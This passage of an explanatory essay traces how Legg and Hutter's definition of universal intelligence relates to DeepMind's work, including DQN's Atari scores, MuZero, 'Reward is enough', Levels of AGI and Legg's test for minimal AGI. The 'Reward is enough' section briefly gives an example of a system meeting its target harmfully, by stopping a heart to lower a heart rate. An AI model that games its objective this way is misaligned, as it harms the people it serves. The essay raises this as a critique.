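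DQN's designers also reduced every change in score to 1, 0 or −1, because points vary enormously between games and the same settings had to work for all of them. As a result, the agent can't tell a small gain from a large one. They set the learning rate by hand instead of using the rule from Legg's thesis that calculates it automatically.

The 2013 version played seven games. It beat earlier learning programs on six of them and an expert human player on three (*Breakout*, *Enduro* and *Pong*). In *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), published in *Nature*, Mnih and colleagues extended the test to 49 games. They trained a new copy of the network on each game with the same design and settings, for the equivalent of about 38 days of play. DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 games. To compare it with a professional games tester, they put random play at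 0% and the tester at 100%:

percentage = 100 × (agent's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 122% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
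| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

DQN passed 75% on 29 of the 49 games, which is the basis for "human-level" in the title. The figure for *Video Pinball* is so high partly because the tester scored barely more than random play. The tester practised each game for only about two hours, and DQN for more than 900. However, the tester already knew from life what ladders, balls and enemies are. If intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet argues, these scores are weak evidence of how intelligent DQN is. Mnih and colleagues had also chosen the settings by trying them on five of the games.

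### What the Atari agent owed to Legg and Hutter

The 2013 paper does not cite Legg and Hutter, and neither Legg nor Hassabis was an author. Both men co-wrote the *Nature* paper, in which Mnih and colleagues said they wanted a single algorithm that could develop a wide range of abilities on varied tasks. They called this a central goal of general artificial intelligence and cited Legg and Hutter's 2007 article on universal intelligence.

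This citation is the clearest written link between the definition and a DeepMind system, but it is a reference for the goal, not the method, and it appeared more than a year after the first results. The definition may have motivated the project from the start, or Legg may have suggested it to his co-authors as a reference for an aim they already had.

The design of the Atari tests fits Legg and Hutter's definition well. Legg and Hutter calculate an agent's score by starting it afresh in each environment, with no memory of the others. In the Atari tests, the agent in this sense is the learning algorithm, since each trained network could play only one game. Like Legg and Hutter's agents, DQN also had to work out what earned points without being told the rules.

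Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simpler environments more weight, Mnih and colleagues counted all 49 games equally and compared the results with a person's. Programmers had designed every game for human eyes and hands. The agent, DQN, also has little in common with AIXI, which predicts what its actions will bring and plans ahead. DQN does neither, and it chooses each action from only the last four frames.

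The methods behind DeepMind's Atari agent, DQN, came from outside Legg's work on universal intelligence. Chris Watkins devised Q-learning in 1989, and Long-Ji Lin introduced the replay of stored experiences in 1992. Silver had studied reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton at Alberta, while Mnih had trained in neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton and Kavukcuoglu under Yann LeCun. Hassabis's background in neuroscience shows in Mnih and colleagues' comparison of their replay method to the hippocampus, a brain structure that appears to replay recent experiences during rest. The 2014 abstract from UCL ELLIS lists deep learning, reinforcement learning and systems neuroscience as the parts of DeepMind's work, and doesn't mention Solomonoff or AIXI.

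All these methods would still have existed without Legg and Hutter's definition. A group of reinforcement learning researchers might well have set itself the same goal, since their field had always studied agents that learn from reward in unfamiliar environments. The definition more likely contributed a precise statement of the goal, and perhaps the confidence to make it a company's main project.

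Work on approximating AIXI later had some technical influence. DQN scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge* because the player must climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before earning any points, and random actions almost never achieve this. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Sriram Srinivasan, Georg Ostrovski and colleagues, including Schaul, gave the agent a bonus for seeing unfamiliar screens. They used a model that predicts pixels, and measured how much the probability it assigned to a screen rose after it was updated on that screen once. A large rise meant that the screen was new. The model descended from the tree-based predictor in MC-AIXI. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the game's first level, compared with two for the agent without it.

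Silver worked in both traditions, co-authoring the work on MC-AIXI before leading DeepMind's AlphaGo project. In 2019 his group produced MuZero, which mastered go, chess, shogi and the Atari games. Like MC-AIXI, MuZero learns a model of a game and searches through possible futures. But the search method originally came from go programs, and MC-AIXI's designers had borrowed it too, so the resemblance doesn't prove that AIXI inspired MuZero.

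### "Reward is enough"

In 2021 Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed in *Reward Is Enough* that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment could produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. It needs perception to recognise good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and some understanding of other squirrels, which might steal from its stores. Nobody has to set each ability as a separate goal, because a squirrel without them would go hungry.

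Legg and Hutter had used reward to measure intelligence, whereas Silver and colleagues proposed it as a cause of intelligence and thought a single complicated environment might be sufficient. They took their description of intelligence from John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who had called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. McCarthy's description and Sutton's long-standing "reward hypothesis" give the proposal sources independent of Legg.

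Raia Hadsell, then DeepMind's director of robotics, doubted that anyone could design a single reward so all-consuming that it would drive an agent to learn everything else. Silver answered that almost any reward might do if the environment was complex enough, and that there could be many forms of intelligence, each with its own target. He acknowledged that he could not guarantee that sufficiently powerful algorithms exist. *DeepMind* (2022), a post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, excerpts both speakers' remarks from DeepMind's podcast.

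Silver's answer makes the hypothesis hard to test, because if an agent fails to become intelligent, a supporter can say that the environment was too simple or the algorithm too weak. His answer also leaves out whether people would want the result. One reader of the excerpts objected that if nearly any reward produces intelligence, a highly capable machine could have nearly any goal, including a harmful one.

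Peter Vamplew, Benjamin Smith, Johan Källström and colleagues made a more technical criticism in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). They argued that animals have several separate drives, and that combining competing aims into one number hides the conflicts between them. Suppose a cleaning robot gets one point for each room it tidies and loses five for each vase it breaks. A total of 5 could mean five tidy rooms, or ten tidy rooms and a broken vase. An agent that tracks the two separately could learn to refuse the second outcome even if its total were higher. The same criticism applies to Υ, which also records success as a single number.

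By April 2025 Silver was more cautious about the choice of reward. He told the podcast's host, Hannah Fry, that a person might state a goal such as better health and the system could work out which measurements to improve. Fry pointed out that a system told only to lower her resting heart rate could succeed by stopping her heart. Silver replied that people's feedback should keep changing the mix of measurements, though he did not claim to have solved the problem. Under this proposal, reward would depend partly on the agent's understanding of what people want, whereas in Legg and Hutter's framework it comes only from the environment.

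### Legg's change of yardstick

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and in December the new Google DeepMind announced Gemini. Like other leading models, Gemini learns first from data made mostly by people, whereas an Atari agent starts with no knowledge and learns from its score in the game.

Legg nevertheless saw the new models as a confirmation of his thesis. He told Patel that adding search and a reward signal to an extremely good sequence predictor gives an AIXI-like agent, so building the predictor solves much of the problem. He considered large AI models to be such predictors. He thought they would also need search to go beyond their training data, and compared this with AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game, an unlikely move whose strength the program discovered by searching ahead.

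This describes the similarity well but poorly explains how DeepMind came to build Gemini. OpenAI led the way in enlarging language models. According to *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated the gains from scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. If the theory had guided the company, Legg might have been expected to pursue scale early, since he had written his thesis on universal prediction. He had discussed text compression in that thesis, but as a test of intelligence rather than a way to train a machine.

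His definition of the goal had changed too. He told Patel that searching for a completely universal measure had helped him see intelligence as the ability to perform well across many kinds of task. But nobody had settled which reference machine to use, and he now thought the most natural choice emphasised the kind of environment people live in. Human-level intelligence is known to be possible because humans have it, and its effects on the world show how powerful it is. A machine that matched it would also transform the economy.

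The step is smaller than it looks, because Legg and Veness had considered a reference machine based on the real world in 2011. But it means no longer trying to define intelligence without reference to people.

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Noah Fiedel and colleagues, including Legg, published in November 2023, applies the new approach. Morris and colleagues classify a system by how well it performs and by whether it is "narrow", meaning confined to one kind of task, or "general", meaning able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Their classification uses no equation or reference machine.

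| Level | Compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Smart speakers | None |
| 3. Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults | Image generators | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | In the top 1% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
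| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Each level ranks a system against a population, as IQ does, an approach Legg and Hutter had thought unsuitable for machines. But anyone can understand what the levels mean, and researchers can estimate them with ordinary tests. Deep Blue, which comes near the bottom under Υ, ranks almost at the top of the narrow column. The scheme rates breadth and skill separately, whereas Υ combines them in one sum. Like Legg and Hutter, Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they can do instead of how they work.

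In December 2025 Legg gave a stricter version. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do, and "full AGI" for one that can achieve everything the human mind can, including the work of exceptional scientists and composers. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

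Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. A system would first take a large collection of tests for which typical human performance is known, and failing any one of them would rule it out. Then a team with access to the system's internals would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do but the system can't. If they found none, he would accept the system as AGI for practical purposes.

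The methods would give different results for a nearly complete system. Suppose a machine matches typical skilled adults on 99 out of 100 cognitive tasks and can't do the last. Morris and colleagues require the stated level on most tasks, so the machine could still count as "competent" AGI, but it would fail Legg's test. Its Υ score would lose only the weight of the environments that involve the missing task, which could be tiny. Legg's test is useful for checking whether a machine still has surprising gaps, but it doesn't show which of two failing machines is closer to passing.

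Legg also told Fry that every definition of artificial superintelligence he had tried had significant problems, although he had earlier used AIXI as a theoretical model of superintelligence. He was surer that machines could surpass the brain, and repeated the hardware argument from his thesis with new figures, such as 200 megawatts of power for a data centre compared with about 20 watts for a brain.

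Hassabis likewise uses the human mind as his standard for AGI. In December 2025 he publicly disputed LeCun's claim that general intelligence does not exist because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

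Taken literally, that last claim conflicts with the proof in Legg's thesis that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence from its digits. It is easier to defend if it means that such a system could compute anything computable once somebody taught it the right procedure. Either way, Hassabis was distinguishing DeepMind's goal from the property that Legg and Hutter named their measure after.

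Researchers at Google DeepMind still work on the mathematics of universal prediction. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang, Anian Ruoss, Paul-Ambroise Duquenne and colleagues, including Orseau, Hutter and Veness, used the close connection between predicting data and compressing it. They found that a language model trained mainly on text could compress images and speech into less space than standard formats designed for them. The comparison left out the size of the model, which is far larger than the files.

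In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya, Tim Genewein, Hutter and colleagues came closer to the original theory in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs and showed that, under ideal conditions, this training leads towards Solomonoff's predictor. The programs were written in a variant of BF, the language Legg and Veness had used for AIQ. The networks were small and the data artificial, so the work only tests whether neural networks can approximate the theory. Gemini's training does not depend on it.
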